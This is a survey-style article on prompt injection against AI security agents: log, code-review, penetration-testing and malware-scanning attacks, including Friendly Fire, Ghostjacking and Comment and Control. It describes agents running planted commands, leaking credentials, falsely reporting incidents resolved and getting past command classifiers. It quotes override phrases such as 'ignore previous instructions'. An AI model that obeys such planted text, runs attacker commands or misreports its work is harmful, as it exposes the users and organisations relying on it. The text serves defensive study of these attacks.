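Telling the agent only to report helped a lot. Gemini ran the planted command in 1.9% of trials, down from 53.8%, and every other model ran it in at most one trial out of 160, except Llama, which still ran it in 30% of trials. The instruction didn't remove the tools for running commands, so it worked only if the model followed it. Using it also means giving up automatic repair, which is the reason to connect such tools.

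### Comparing the results with harmless logs

The controls contained ordinary errors and reports of closed incidents, some of which listed commands that someone had already run. Llama ran dangerous commands in 44% of the control trials. As Shah points out, an agent that runs every command it reads in a log is dangerous even without an attacker.

Injection led Claude Opus 4.6 to run planted commands, but its overall rate of dangerous commands does not show this effect. That rate was slightly higher on the controls (18%) than on the attack texts (15.6%). Opus ran a dangerous command in 25 attack trials, and in 14 of them it was the planted command, which did not appear in the controls. In the other 11, about 7% of attack trials, Opus composed the dangerous command itself, a lower rate than on the controls. Perhaps it became more cautious when it detected an injection, but with only ten control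 texts the difference could also be chance.

Sonnet, by contrast, never ran the planted command, but it ran other dangerous commands in 31 attack trials and in none of the 50 control trials. Shah describes these as investigation and repair commands that Sonnet produced itself under the influence of the planted text. Sonnet recognised the injection in most trials, so detection didn't prevent this influence entirely. Devstral and Kimi were also influenced much more often than they were fully hijacked. Devstral ran the planted command in 25 trials but some dangerous command in 92.

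Sonnet's rate of 19.4%, against zero for the controls, probably reflects a real effect, but the evidence is weaker than 160 trials would suggest, because five trials with the same text aren't independent. The 31 cases must have come from at least seven different texts. If they came from exactly seven, and those seven were spread at random among all 42 texts, there would be about a one in eight chance that none of them was among the ten controls.

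The zero for planted commands may also make Sonnet look slightly safer than it is, because the harness stopped those 31 trials at the first dangerous command, before Sonnet had a chance to run the planted one. Shah had a good reason to stop there, since the harness's response to an intercepted command could influence what the model did next. The word-for-word test is also strict. In one case, Gemini removed a suspicious web address from the planted command and then tried to run the rest, which would have changed a setting.

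LogJack tested no commercial product. Its harness accepted any command, and Shah says the results are an upper bound on the damage for agents with narrower tools. That bound accounts only for differences in tools, though, and an attacker who revises the text after each failure might do better than LogJack's 32 fixed texts. Shah also wrote all the texts by hand and identified dangerous commands with an unvalidated list of patterns.

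### Attacks through real logs and tools

The attack that rewrote a website's DNS records, which direct its visitors and email, came from Tenet, a start-up that sells protection against rogue agents. Tenet presented it as Ghostjacking at DEF CON in August 2026. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, Cloudflare's firewall blocked the attacker's request and logged it word for word. When an analyst asked an agent to review the event, the agent read the text planted in the log, pointed the company's domain at the attacker's and reported the issue as resolved.

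SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports a 90% success rate against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, the model that never ran Shah's planted commands. The two tests used different harnesses, and the attackers wrote their texts in different ways. Tenet used another AI agent to develop the attack, and each refusal from the target revealed wording that it would accept. Sonnet's zero in LogJack therefore can't be generalized beyond Shah's 32 texts. Tenet's figure is also uncertain. Tenet told SecurityWeek that the attack worked nine times out of ten, and if that means ten runs, the true rate could be as low as about 55%.

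The DNS attack works only if the agent can both read the firewall's log and change Cloudflare's settings. Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a set-up that might be vulnerable, including six Fortune 500 companies. This figure is an estimate of exposure, since the organisations may have had other controls. Other defences may not stop the attack, because endpoint software treats the agent's actions as authorised.

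Tenet also showed how one agent can mislead another. Sentry, a service that collects software errors, has an agent called Seer. Seer read a fake error report and presented the attacker's suggested fix as its own finding. A coding agent acted on that finding and ran a malicious package. The attacker's text is harder to recognise as an outsider's when it arrives as a trusted tool's conclusion. Vendors that split an investigation among several agents could have the same problem.

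In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, Nakajima (2026) tested the idea on Velociraptor, a security tool that investigators use to collect evidence from many machines and run commands on them. Nakajima connected Velociraptor to a language model through MCP. The attacker, who already controlled one Windows machine, planted text in the settings of a scheduled task, including characters that imitated the end of Velociraptor's structured reply.

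In one demonstration the agent reported finding no threat. In another it reported that Microsoft Edge's genuine updater was malicious and gave made-up reasons. The most serious demonstration used the loop. The planted text contained only an instruction to open a note on the suspect machine, a normal step for an investigator. The note then led the agent to run the attacker's program with Velociraptor's high privileges. Nakajima also got the agent to run commands on a second machine and send data to an outside service.

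Nakajima published success rates only for hiding evidence. The table shows how often this worked in 50 trials for each combination of model and analyst request.

| Analyst's request | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured report | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 100% | 34% | 44% | 10% |
| Brief review | 100% | 96% | 72% | 34% |
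| Casual request | 98% | 74% | 88% | 0% |

Qwen went from complete failure to complete success when the honest analyst's request changed. Nakajima credits the fixed format of the structured report. But the new request also listed warning signs to look for and included a sample answer already marked as suspicious. A model that copied the sample would have passed the test. This copying would have shown up as false alarms in trials on a clean machine, but the published results include no such trials.

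### False alarms that disrupt the organisation

An invented accusation does limited harm while a person still decides what to do about it. Few published experiments let an agent act on one. The closest is Xuan Dong Nguyen's test of a deployed detection and response system, in which a model read logs and changed firewall rules without human approval. The attacker had no access to the SOC and could only generate activity on a monitored machine. Without defences, planted text caused a harmful action in three of eight scenarios. In one, the system blocked its own network gateway, which connects the network to the outside. A log entry can therefore lead a security system to cause an outage itself, but the test covered only one model in one deployment, which is too little to tell how common the problem is.

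Agents that maintain IT systems are vulnerable to a related trick. These agents read logs and performance measurements, diagnose faults and repair them. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) studied how false data can make them repair something that isn't broken. Schneier on Security's *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (2025) gives the example of an agent replacing an installed package with an older, vulnerable version, which opens a way in for an attacker. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises the same work as showing that crafted requests could steer agents into compromising their own clusters (groups of servers that run as one system). These agents weren't security products, but they read similar data and had similar powers.

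Addington (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, tried to measure the danger with 50 synthetic incidents. Five used forged logs to implicate the company's own machines, and ten contained prompt injection. An unprotected GPT-4 agent took a destructive or incorrect action in 22% of runs on these 15 cases, compared with 14% of runs on 15 unusual but harmless incidents. With five runs per case, that is roughly 17 failures in 75 runs against 11, a difference that could easily be due to chance. As with Opus, much of the danger may have existed without an attacker.

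The paper combines the forged logs with the injection cases, so readers can't tell how often forgery alone worked. Its figures are also hard to reconcile. When Addington switched off one check in an otherwise protected agent, eight of the ten injections succeeded. Eight failures out of 15 would already be 53%, but the agent with no protection reportedly failed in only 22% of runs.

Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) tested their own response agent in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*. The model could choose only from a short list of actions, such as blocking an address or stopping a program, and other software turned its choice into a command. The researchers sent 54 alerts from simulated attacks, and the agent proposed 41 actions. It correctly proposed blocking the address of someone guessing passwords 36 times, including in a case with planted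 text. Once, it proposed stopping a program but picked the wrong target. The other four times, it proposed blocking an address when the scenario called for disabling a stolen account, which would leave the thief free to log in from elsewhere. A person had to approve every action, and the system carried out none.

Koutidis and colleagues say that their checks stopped both kinds of error. The invalid program target would have failed the format check. But the address checks they describe also test only the format, not who owns the address. The company's own gateway, which Nguyen's system blocked, has a valid address and would pass them.

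Other harms are so far supported only by argument. Addington warns that an agent could isolate a domain controller, the server that handles logins for a whole company, and Koutidis and colleagues warn that a wrong response in a factory could stop physical equipment. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* suggests that planted text could lead an investigating agent to use tools outside the scope of its investigation. *PocketAgents* (2026), which describes a library of autonomous defence agents, acknowledges that a crafted log line could steer them to a wrong conclusion. Seymour's poster lists decoy investigations and attacker-directed tool calls among the expected outcomes but gives no success rates.

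None of these experiments tested a commercial SOC agent such as Charlotte or Security Copilot. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports little documentation beyond marketing material on how vendors' SOC agents work. Outsiders can't tell how closely the experiments resemble these products without knowing which actions an agent can take alone and which log fields its model reads.

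## AI tools that review code or test networks, attacked by what they examine

Code review and penetration testing agents run commands while they read material that an attacker may have written. A code review agent may need to run a program to check whether a suspected flaw is real, and a penetration testing agent sends repeated attacks and studies the results. These commands run with the agent's permissions, so an attacker who steers the agent can use those permissions.

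Code review and penetration testing also make a planted command harder to recognise. A SOC agent has little reason to run a program mentioned in a log, but a security reviewer often runs a project's own tests, and a penetration tester looks for commands and encoded text that might reveal a way in.

Several of these tools come from AI laboratories rather than security vendors. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI are general coding agents that developers run from a command line or inside automated jobs. Anthropic and OpenAI also promote theirs for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, but a successful attack on Claude Code during a security review is still evidence about a general agent. Two of the tools discussed here, Claude Code Security Review and Cybersecurity AI, exist only for security work.

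### Friendly Fire

In July 2026, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute published an attack they call Friendly Fire. They took a copy of geopy, an open-source library that looks up geographic coordinates, added a few files, and told an agent to test the library's security. During the review, the agent ran a program they had hidden among the files, which is remote code execution on the machine of the user who requested the review.

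The added documentation recommended a script as the project's usual security check. The script referred to well-known testing tools but also started the hidden program, which decoy files made look harmless. The agents inspected these files and decided that the script was safe to run. The documentation contained no openly harmful instructions, but it made a false claim about the script's purpose, and the agents acted on that claim because they had been asked to test security. The texts that fooled the triage models in Canale's simulation worked in much the same way.

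Khlaaf and Milanov tested four versions of Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8, and one version of Codex, running GPT-5.5. Claude Code ran in "auto-mode" and Codex in "auto-review". In both modes, an AI classifier decides which commands the agent can run without asking a person.

The AI Now brief calls this an out-of-the-box configuration because it needs no plugins or special settings files. The Hacker News (2026) describes it more precisely as a stock install with the autonomous mode switched on. A user who had to approve each command would have had a chance to refuse this one. Vaughan (2026), in *The Friendly Fire Exploit*, argues that Codex's default settings would have blocked the attack. Khlaaf and Milanov anticipate this kind of objection, arguing that stricter modes defeat the purpose of automation by requiring a person at the keyboard throughout, and that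 people who approve many requests tend to stop reading them. They cite research on that tendency but didn't test it with this attack.

They also don't give a success rate, saying only that they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success". They give better evidence that the attack transfers between models. They wrote the files to fool Sonnet 4.6, and the same files worked unchanged on the other three models. In some runs, Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files weren't part of the official library, and Opus 4.8 noticed that the program didn't match the source code it was supposedly built from, but both ran the program anyway. In Shah's LogJack tests, recognising the planted text didn't fully protect Sonnet 4.6 either.

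The researchers also asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained any prompt injection, and neither model found it. Claude Code does catch cruder attempts. In May 2026 the maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing tool, added a line telling AI agents to delete code. Claude Code detected the line and stopped, but some other agents didn't.

A maintainer with a grudge could add such files to a library. An attacker could also break into a trusted project, and the tampered version would then spread to everyone who installs updates automatically. Some companies might use an agent to check each update for this kind of tampering, and the check itself would set off the attack.

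A sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, would contain some of the damage. Khlaaf and Milanov warn that sandboxes also have flaws, and cite two in Claude Code's sandbox. Their demonstration ended once the hidden program ran, and they didn't try to break out of a sandbox, so their claim that sandboxes are insufficient rests on those flaws.

The attack fell outside both companies' policies for reporting security flaws, but the researchers informed them anyway. ITPro asked Anthropic and OpenAI for comment and had received no reply when it published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against*.

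### Automated reviews on GitHub

Friendly Fire begins when somebody asks for a review. On GitHub, where many developers keep their code, an outsider can often start one by submitting a bug report (an issue) or a proposed change (a pull request) to a public project. Many projects run an automated job on each new submission, and that job may hold passwords or access keys for other services.

Aonan Guan, a security engineer, found with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University that attackers could take over three AI agents through text submitted to them. Guan disclosed the attack in April 2026 and named it Comment and Control, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. One target was Claude Code Security Review, which Anthropic designed to check code for vulnerabilities. An instruction in the title of a pull request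 made it run commands, collect credentials and publish them as a security finding, so the attacker needed no server to receive them.

Gemini CLI's automated version publicly posted its full access key after reading an issue and its comments. The third agent, GitHub's Copilot, was harder to attack. GitHub had added three protections around the model: it removed secrets from the agent's environment, scanned the agent's output for secrets, and restricted its network connections. According to a copy of Guan's post on ThreatCluster, he bypassed all three. He hid the instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display, and a person had to assign the issue to Copilot before the attack could begin.

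Projects using these tools were not necessarily exposed, because GitHub by default withholds secrets from pull requests that come from an outsider's copy of a project. Anthropic had also disclosed that Claude Code Security Review was "not hardened against prompt injection" in a system card, a safety document published with a new model. *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* quotes the card, and OODA Loop's brief of the same title is the source for GitHub's default. The limitation is awkward for a tool meant to examine possibly malicious code, and someone setting up the reviewer could easily miss it in a document about a model.

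All three companies confirmed the findings. Anthropic rated the flaw critical and blocked one of the commands Guan used. Google added warnings to Gemini's instructions, and GitHub classified the problem as a known limitation of the design. Guan told SecurityWeek that the review agent still had more tools than a review needs. He believes the attack on it would still work with different text, but he didn't attempt a full bypass after the fix.

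Criminals had already used planted text to attack an AI agent. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) quotes an account of an attack on Cline, a coding assistant whose developers used an AI agent to process bug reports. On 28 January 2026, someone submitted an issue whose title looked like a performance report but contained an instruction for the agent to install a package. The attacker then had to exploit several more weaknesses before getting a malicious package into an official Cline update.

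### Novee's findings in three harnesses

Elad Meged builds penetration testing agents at the security company Novee. He tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in their makers' own GitHub projects, with the makers' own settings, so the flaws he found were not caused by a customer's configuration. Novee disclosed the flaws in late July 2026, and Meged presented the full attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August. Most of the jobs he attacked sorted bug reports or answered requests from developers rather than reviewing code for security, but a security review run through the same harness could have the same flaws.

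The table gives the main points from Arent, who took notes at the talk, and from Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*.

| Product | What failed | What the attacker gained | The maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first flaw | A checker approved a command that looked harmless as text but started another program | Code execution and the job's credentials | Anthropic removed most command access |
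| Claude Code, second flaw | Some commands that needed no approval could read files outside the project | Secrets, which the job then published in its own report | Anthropic closed that output route |
| Claude Code, third flaw | The agent could open pages on approved sites without asking, including a site where anyone can publish | Secrets, spelled out through the site's public download counters | Anthropic patched it as CVE-2026-54316 |
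| Gemini CLI | The harness hid secrets from the agent's process but left them readable in the process that had started it, and it didn't enforce a limit on commands | Credentials and write access to the project | Google rated the flaw 10.0 and redesigned its trust rules |
| Codex | An early step could write a file that a later, more powerful step treated as trusted instructions | Control of the later step | OpenAI separated the steps and made the sandbox read-only |

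The first Claude Code flaw got past 23 checks that searched the command's text for known tricks. The text contained none, but the command was dangerous because of how another program interpreted one of its options. When Meged reported the second flaw, Anthropic at first replied that the file restriction was never meant as a security barrier. Meged then used the flaw to steal secrets.

The Gemini flaw could have done the most harm. Any GitHub user could trigger the job by opening an issue, and write access would have let an attacker tamper with software that many other organisations install. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* reports no confirmed widespread exploitation of these flaws when Novee disclosed them.

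Accounts of the Codex result differ. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, introduces the research as having stolen secrets from all three vendors' projects. Underhill and Mynavi News list stolen credentials for Claude Code and Gemini CLI, but only lasting control of the agent's instructions for Codex. Arent reports that the later Codex step held an access token, so theft might have been possible. The vendors fixed the flaws before Novee published. Underhill adds that other organisations may still be exposed if they built multi-step jobs like OpenAI's.

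Meged argues in Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* that prompt injection was "just the delivery mechanism" and that the vulnerabilities lay in the harness's rules for what to trust. In the second Claude Code attack, for instance, the harness allowed a command because the command only read a file, then published the output because publishing was the default. Each decision could be reasonable alone, but together they let a stranger read the project's secrets.

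He proposes checking again wherever one component uses another's output, because a label such as "read-only" may no longer be accurate there. He says each of Anthropic's patches showed him where to look next. He also criticises bug bounties for treating such flaws as separate when they share a cause.

### Penetration testing agents taken over by their targets

A penetration testing agent connects to systems that may be hostile, and those systems can send it instructions. Researchers first explored this as a defence, including in two papers from October 2024. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) described planting text in a server's banner, the short greeting it sends to anyone who connects, where an attacking agent would read it during an ordinary scan. The paper compares such agents to unskilled hackers, who are also willing to run untrusted code. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024)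 also proposed prompt injection as a defence against attacks run by language models. Criminals can use the same technique against a legitimate tester's agent.

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, showed that a tool security professionals use can be attacked through what it examines. The tool, Cybersecurity AI (CAI), is an open framework for agents that scan systems and exploit their weaknesses. Rynning discovered the flaw and reported it to CAI's developers, who include Mayoral-Vilches.

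In the main demonstration, CAI examined a web server that the attacker controlled. The server's first reply was ordinary, but the next claimed that the page had a vulnerability and supplied an encoded command. In under 20 seconds, CAI reported finding a flaw in the target, decoded the command and prepared to run it. The command would have given the attacker control of the tester's machine, but the researchers stopped it before it ran. In another demonstration, CAI sent the attacker the settings of the tester's machine, including an access key.

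CAI had put markers around the server's reply to label it as data. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning think the markers backfired by making the text look more trustworthy. That is possible, but their trial counts include no comparison with and without markers, so it is safer to conclude only that the markers didn't prevent the attack.

Attacks on CAI succeeded in 128 of 140 attempts (91.4%), with 14 variants tried ten times each. Plain commands worked in all 20 attempts and encoded ones in 39 of 40. The least successful variant, which hid the command in a comment, worked seven times out of ten. In Pandey and Bhujang's study, by contrast, text that merely looked encoded never worked against the model. CAI received text that really was encoded, and it had the tools to decode it and good reason to do so.

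The paper also claims "100% exploitation success rates", which can only mean that each of the 14 variants worked at least once. It is unclear which protections were active, because the results describe CAI as unprotected, while an earlier passage describes testing the variants with CAI's existing guardrails on.

The researchers then added four layers of defence. CAI ran in an isolated environment, searched web replies for signs of injection, refused to write certain kinds of script, and checked both its inputs and its proposed commands. With these in place, none of the 140 attempts succeeded, an encouraging result for a defence that didn't change the model. However, CAI's own developers already knew the 14 attacks when they designed the filters, and at least one filter looked for specific wording used in the attacks. The trials don't show how well the filters would work against an attacker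 who knew about them and wrote different attacks. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning call the protection fragile and expect new model abilities to create ways around it.

### Whether the model or the harness is at fault

Khlaaf and Milanov blame the model's inability to separate instructions from data, and they say no change to the model will fix this. Roey Eliyahu, who runs Salt Security, similarly told ITPro that an attack that works unchanged across two vendors and four models results from how such agents work and can't be an ordinary bug. But three of the four models ran in the same harness, and both harnesses let a classifier approve commands, so a shared harness design could explain the result about as well as a shared weakness in the models.

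Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning give a more technical argument based on attention, the calculation by which a model combines information from different parts of its text:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The model turns each token into three lists of numbers: a query (Q), a key (K) and a value (V). It compares one token's query with the keys of the tokens it can draw on, and the better a key matches, the more of that token's value enters the result. The key length, $d_k$, keeps the scores at a workable size, and softmax converts them into shares that add up to one. The formula has no term for who wrote a token or whether the writer had any authority.

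The attention formula shows why a model has no fixed barrier between instructions and data. But training determines the queries, keys and values, so an attacker's words may affect the output less than the owner's do. Some models can therefore be much harder to fool than others, as the differences in Shah's results suggest.

The best evidence for Meged's side is that the vendors blocked his attacks by changing the harness. Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal of the security company Check Point reached a similar view after finding eleven flaws in popular software for building agents, including LangChain and Microsoft's Agent Framework. *Black Hat 2026* (Vaughan, 2026) summarizes their view as being that the framework is the bug, not prompt injection.

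But repairing the harness has limits too. According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code*, the last of Meged's three flaws affected Claude Code until version 2.1.163. Friendly Fire, which worked on three later versions, didn't need that flaw because it persuaded the agent that running the program was part of the job. The harness still wrongly allowed the program to run, but in auto-mode an AI classifier in the harness makes that decision, so Meged's distinction between model and harness is much less clear.

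Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI takes a position between the two in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. He agrees that the underlying problem is in how models handle language and that training won't remove it, but disagrees that this makes agents unsuitable for defence. In his view, the danger comes from giving one process untrusted data, the ability to run commands and access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier to keep them apart. Guan similarly complained that the agents had powerful tools and secret keys in the same place as text from strangers.

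The disagreement affects what a buyer should do. In its summary of the research, the AI Now Institute advises organisations not to use agents in cyber defence at all. It also advises against letting any agent read untrusted data if the agent can run code or if people use its output to make security decisions. The second condition would exclude even an assistant that only labels alerts, because analysts act on its labels. Friendly Fire is good evidence for the warning about running code, but the log experiments are better evidence about assistants that can't run anything.

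Mahammadli's position seems closest to the evidence. A company can't remove the weakness from a model it rents, but it can decide which keys and machines the agent can reach. A review agent in an isolated machine with no credentials might still have run the hidden program in geopy, but the attacker would have found little to steal. The agent might still have reported that the library was safe.

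## Malware and phishing written to mislead AI analysis

Friendly Fire needed an agent that would run the hidden program. Many security products use a language model only to read a suspicious file, software package or email and report what it does. Some malware authors and phishers now add text meant to spoil that report.

VirusTotal, a Google service that checks uploaded files with dozens of antivirus engines, announced such a feature, Code Insight, at the RSA Conference in 2023. It reads a script and describes its behaviour in plain language. Malware authors disguise their code to get past fixed rules, but a model can often still work out what the code is for. VirusTotal (2024) published examples that traditional engines had missed and Code Insight had explained, including a script that stole WhatsApp session cookies.

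Cohen (2026) explains in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* that a typical scanner sends the model an instruction to act as a malware analyst, followed directly by the file. Cohen works for JFrog, which sells tools for scanning software packages. The model also reads text in source code that the computer ignores, such as comments. In an email, the sender can hide text by shrinking it to nothing or giving it the colour of the background. Many emails also carry a plain-text copy that the mail program doesn't display. Daniel Rapp of the email security company Proofpoint told IEEE Spectrum that in recent attacks the plain-text copy contained the injected text and was completely different from the displayed version.

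An attacker may write this text to get a harmless verdict, so that the file or email gets through. They may instead try to trigger a refusal by imitating a request the model's maker has forbidden, so that the analysis stops before it reports anything. They may also try to make the model do so much processing that the analysis becomes too slow or expensive to finish.

### The dispute over Code Insight

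People began testing prompt injections on Code Insight within days of its announcement. On 12 May 2023, VirusTotal published a Q&A, *VT Code Insight* (2023), to explain why anyone should rely on a model that malware authors could give instructions to. VirusTotal agreed that attackers could confuse the model and compared this to the tricks they already used against antivirus software. It had seen many experiments, but no malware from real attacks that was designed to confuse Code Insight. It refused to filter out such samples because its purpose is to scan everything and let security teams learn from it.

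VirusTotal's main defence was that Code Insight adds to existing detection and doesn't replace it. That is a fair answer for a service that shows the model's report next to results from many other engines. But VirusTotal didn't say how often the experiments had worked, and a customer can copy the feature without the other engines.

In the same post, VirusTotal said that Code Insight sometimes made wrong assumptions about what code was for because, at the time, it received only the code and no other context. A script that downloads and runs a file, for example, could be an ordinary installer or malware. An attacker could supply the missing context with a false comment about the script's purpose.

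### Samples that asked for a harmless verdict

In early June 2025, somebody in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded unfinished malware, apparently named Skynet by its author, to VirusTotal. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes how it looked for signs of a virtual machine, read private login keys and set up a connection through the Tor anonymity network. The malware also contained a plain order to forget all earlier instructions and report that there was no malware.

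Check Point gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. Both ignored the order and continued the analysis. The researchers could only guess at the author's motive, since the program printed the stolen data on the screen instead of sending it anywhere. They expected better attempts to follow, because malware authors had responded to sandboxes by inventing hundreds of ways around them.

A phishing campaign that August may have been designed to waste an AI model's effort. The email, with the subject "Login Expiry Notice", warned Gmail users that their password was about to expire. According to Cyber Security News' *New Gmail Phishing Attack Uses AI Prompt Injection to Evade Detection*, a researcher called Anurag found hidden text in it that was designed to confuse automated analysis. Bhardwaj (2025), in *promptbait*, interprets the text as an attempt to keep the model from labeling the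 email as phishing by sending it into long chains of reasoning. Apostol (2025), in *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection*, calls it only a possible injection. It isn't clear that the text slowed down any real filter.

The intent is clearer in an email that the security company StrongestLayer found. It was sent on 6 September 2025 and posed as an invoice from Booking.com. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* reports that the email contained hidden instructions for a language model to classify it as benign, along with a ready-made low risk assessment. The attachment exploited a Windows flaw from 2022 to download another file, which contained similar text. The attackers had therefore prepared for an AI check at two stages, but SC Media does not report that the text fooled any product.

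In December 2025, Koi Security reported a package on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. The package imitated a popular add-on for ESLint, a tool that checks code for mistakes. As soon as a developer installed it, the package sent the attacker the machine's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys. An unused line in the program claimed that the code was legitimate and had been tested in a safe environment.

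Koi doesn't know whether this sentence fooled any tool. The sentence probably doesn't explain why the package had been available for almost two years, or why it had 18,988 downloads by The Hacker News's (2025) count. OSV's *MAL-2024-1019* (2024), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, shows that the package was already listed as malicious on 20 February 2024. Koi says that npm didn't remove it, and that the databases listed only an old version while the attacker kept publishing new ones. The sentence led Koi to the newest version, because Koi had trained its scanner to look for attempts to manipulate AI tools.

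Google has also made such files easier to find. In *Month of Google TI Search* (2025), a Google employee who posts as Rob_P gives a search for uploads whose AI report mentions phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". The search returns only files that the AI classified as malicious. It is useful for collecting attempts but unreliable for measuring them, because it leaves out any file that misled the model.

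### Phishing emails in 2026

In May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott of the email security company Sublime described phishing emails that hid harmless text rather than instructions to the model. One email, about cloud storage, contained the text of a genuine Adidas newsletter in font size zero. Another, about health insurance, contained part of a romance novel in almost the same colour as the background. The senders apparently hoped that enough harmless text would make the whole message look harmless.

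Bertiger and Wescott call this indirect prompt injection, although it is closer to the old spammers' trick of padding messages with innocent words. A filter that looks for planted instructions would find none. Bertiger and Wescott think the hidden text could change a verdict if it is rich enough and the other signs of phishing are weak. Sublime's product caught both emails. Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen different cases that week, but said, "We did not see it work." Direct instructions to the model accounted for less than 1% of what Sublime saw.

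These figures come from Sublime's own account of what its product caught. The company can count the emails it stopped, and perhaps those a customer reported later, but not the ones nobody noticed. The same limit applies to nearly every sample here, because someone had to recognise it before publishing it.

Sublime found a rarer kind of prompt injection in a credential phishing campaign that used hacked business accounts. In *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, Scholten and Filar (2026) describe small grey text, far below the visible message, that looked like information about the reader's open browser tabs. Part of it was in the first person, as if an AI assistant were describing how it uses that information and ignores embedded commands. Scholten and Filar think the attacker wanted the model to mistake these sentences for its own reasoning. Sublime's analysis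 agent judged the emails malicious, and the listed warning signs included a suspicious redirect and a sender who had never written to the company before.

The phisher may also have pasted the text into the email by mistake. It begins with a remark about very old HTML editors, which Scholten and Filar don't explain. That remark reads like part of a request for an AI assistant to help format an email, and the rest reads like browser details that the assistant received with the request. Scholten and Filar mention other possible purposes, such as tracking, so this sample is weaker evidence of a planned attack than the invoice from StrongestLayer's report.

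Gibney reports in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* that hidden text took control of an email summariser in a laboratory at the security company Forcepoint. The summariser had no safeguards, but a commercial filter normally has some and also checks links and senders.

### Malware that makes the model refuse

In June 2026, researchers found a different kind of text in Shai-Hulud, a malware campaign that spreads through open-source packages. Attackers had infected 23 package versions on PyPI, the main registry for Python code, in a wave called Hades. In one package that Endor Labs examined, the malicious script began with a 99-line comment posing as a classified briefing. The security company Socket, quoted by SC Media, said the comment asked the AI model analyzing the script to help make biological and nuclear weapons, probably so that the model would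 refuse to continue the analysis. Zscaler lists this trick for Hades but not for two other waves of the campaign.

Cohen found a malware sample on npm that also opened with text about weapons, and gave it to several models in the ways people normally use them. Claude blocked the analysis in every setting he tried, including its chatbot and Claude Code. Gemini blocked it when a program called the model directly, but its chatbot found the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the hidden code.

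Cohen blames the guardrails around the models. In the blocked cases, he saw the model begin to flag the suspicious code before the guardrail replaced its answer with a refusal. The file had not misled the models, so training them to distrust it wouldn't have helped. In Shah's LogJack tests, the Claude models were the best at recognising planted commands, so resistance to one kind of text is a poor predictor of resistance to another.

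This is the clearest effect that any of these samples had on widely used models. But Cohen doesn't say how often he repeated each test, and he warns that the results will change as companies adjust their guardrails. He also tested general models, not commercial security scanners. A refusal lets malware through only if the software around the model treats a missing answer as "nothing found". According to an analysis quoted in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026), the text can disrupt weak systems that show the file to a model first, but pattern matching and behavioural checks still work. Cohen's sample, for instance, was described as containing only type definitions, but it ran a script during installation, which a simple rule can detect.

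### What Google counted on the web

The best-known figure for growth in these attacks is a 32% rise between November 2025 and February 2026. Google researchers got it by looking for indirect prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. They searched for well-known injection phrases, used Gemini to flag matches that seemed out of place on their pages, and checked the results by hand. Most of the raw matches were harmless, because research papers and security articles often quote these phrases.

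The 32% applies only to the category that Google called malicious. That category included a few attempts to steal data and some commands meant to delete the reader's files, but most of it seemed to be experiments or pranks. Google put jokes, advice to AI summarisers and attempts to promote a business in other categories. One site tried to waste AI readers' time by luring them to a page that never finishes loading.

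Google published no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The scan also left out most social media and could miss any injection that avoided the familiar phrases, probably including Sublime's hidden newsletter. Most importantly, Google counted text on pages and didn't measure whether an AI system read a page or followed its instructions, so attempts could have risen by a third while successes fell. The pages were mainly meant for assistants that browse the web, so we can learn very little from the count about malware written for security scanners.

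There are other signs of growing interest. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several websites, which suggests shared tools. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated coordinated campaign. In July 2026, Proofpoint found sellers advertising kits for such attacks from about $150 a month. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Proofpoint had not established that anyone was using these techniques widely. Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that he had seen no evidence of routine, large-scale use in email.

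### One detector among several, or the only judge

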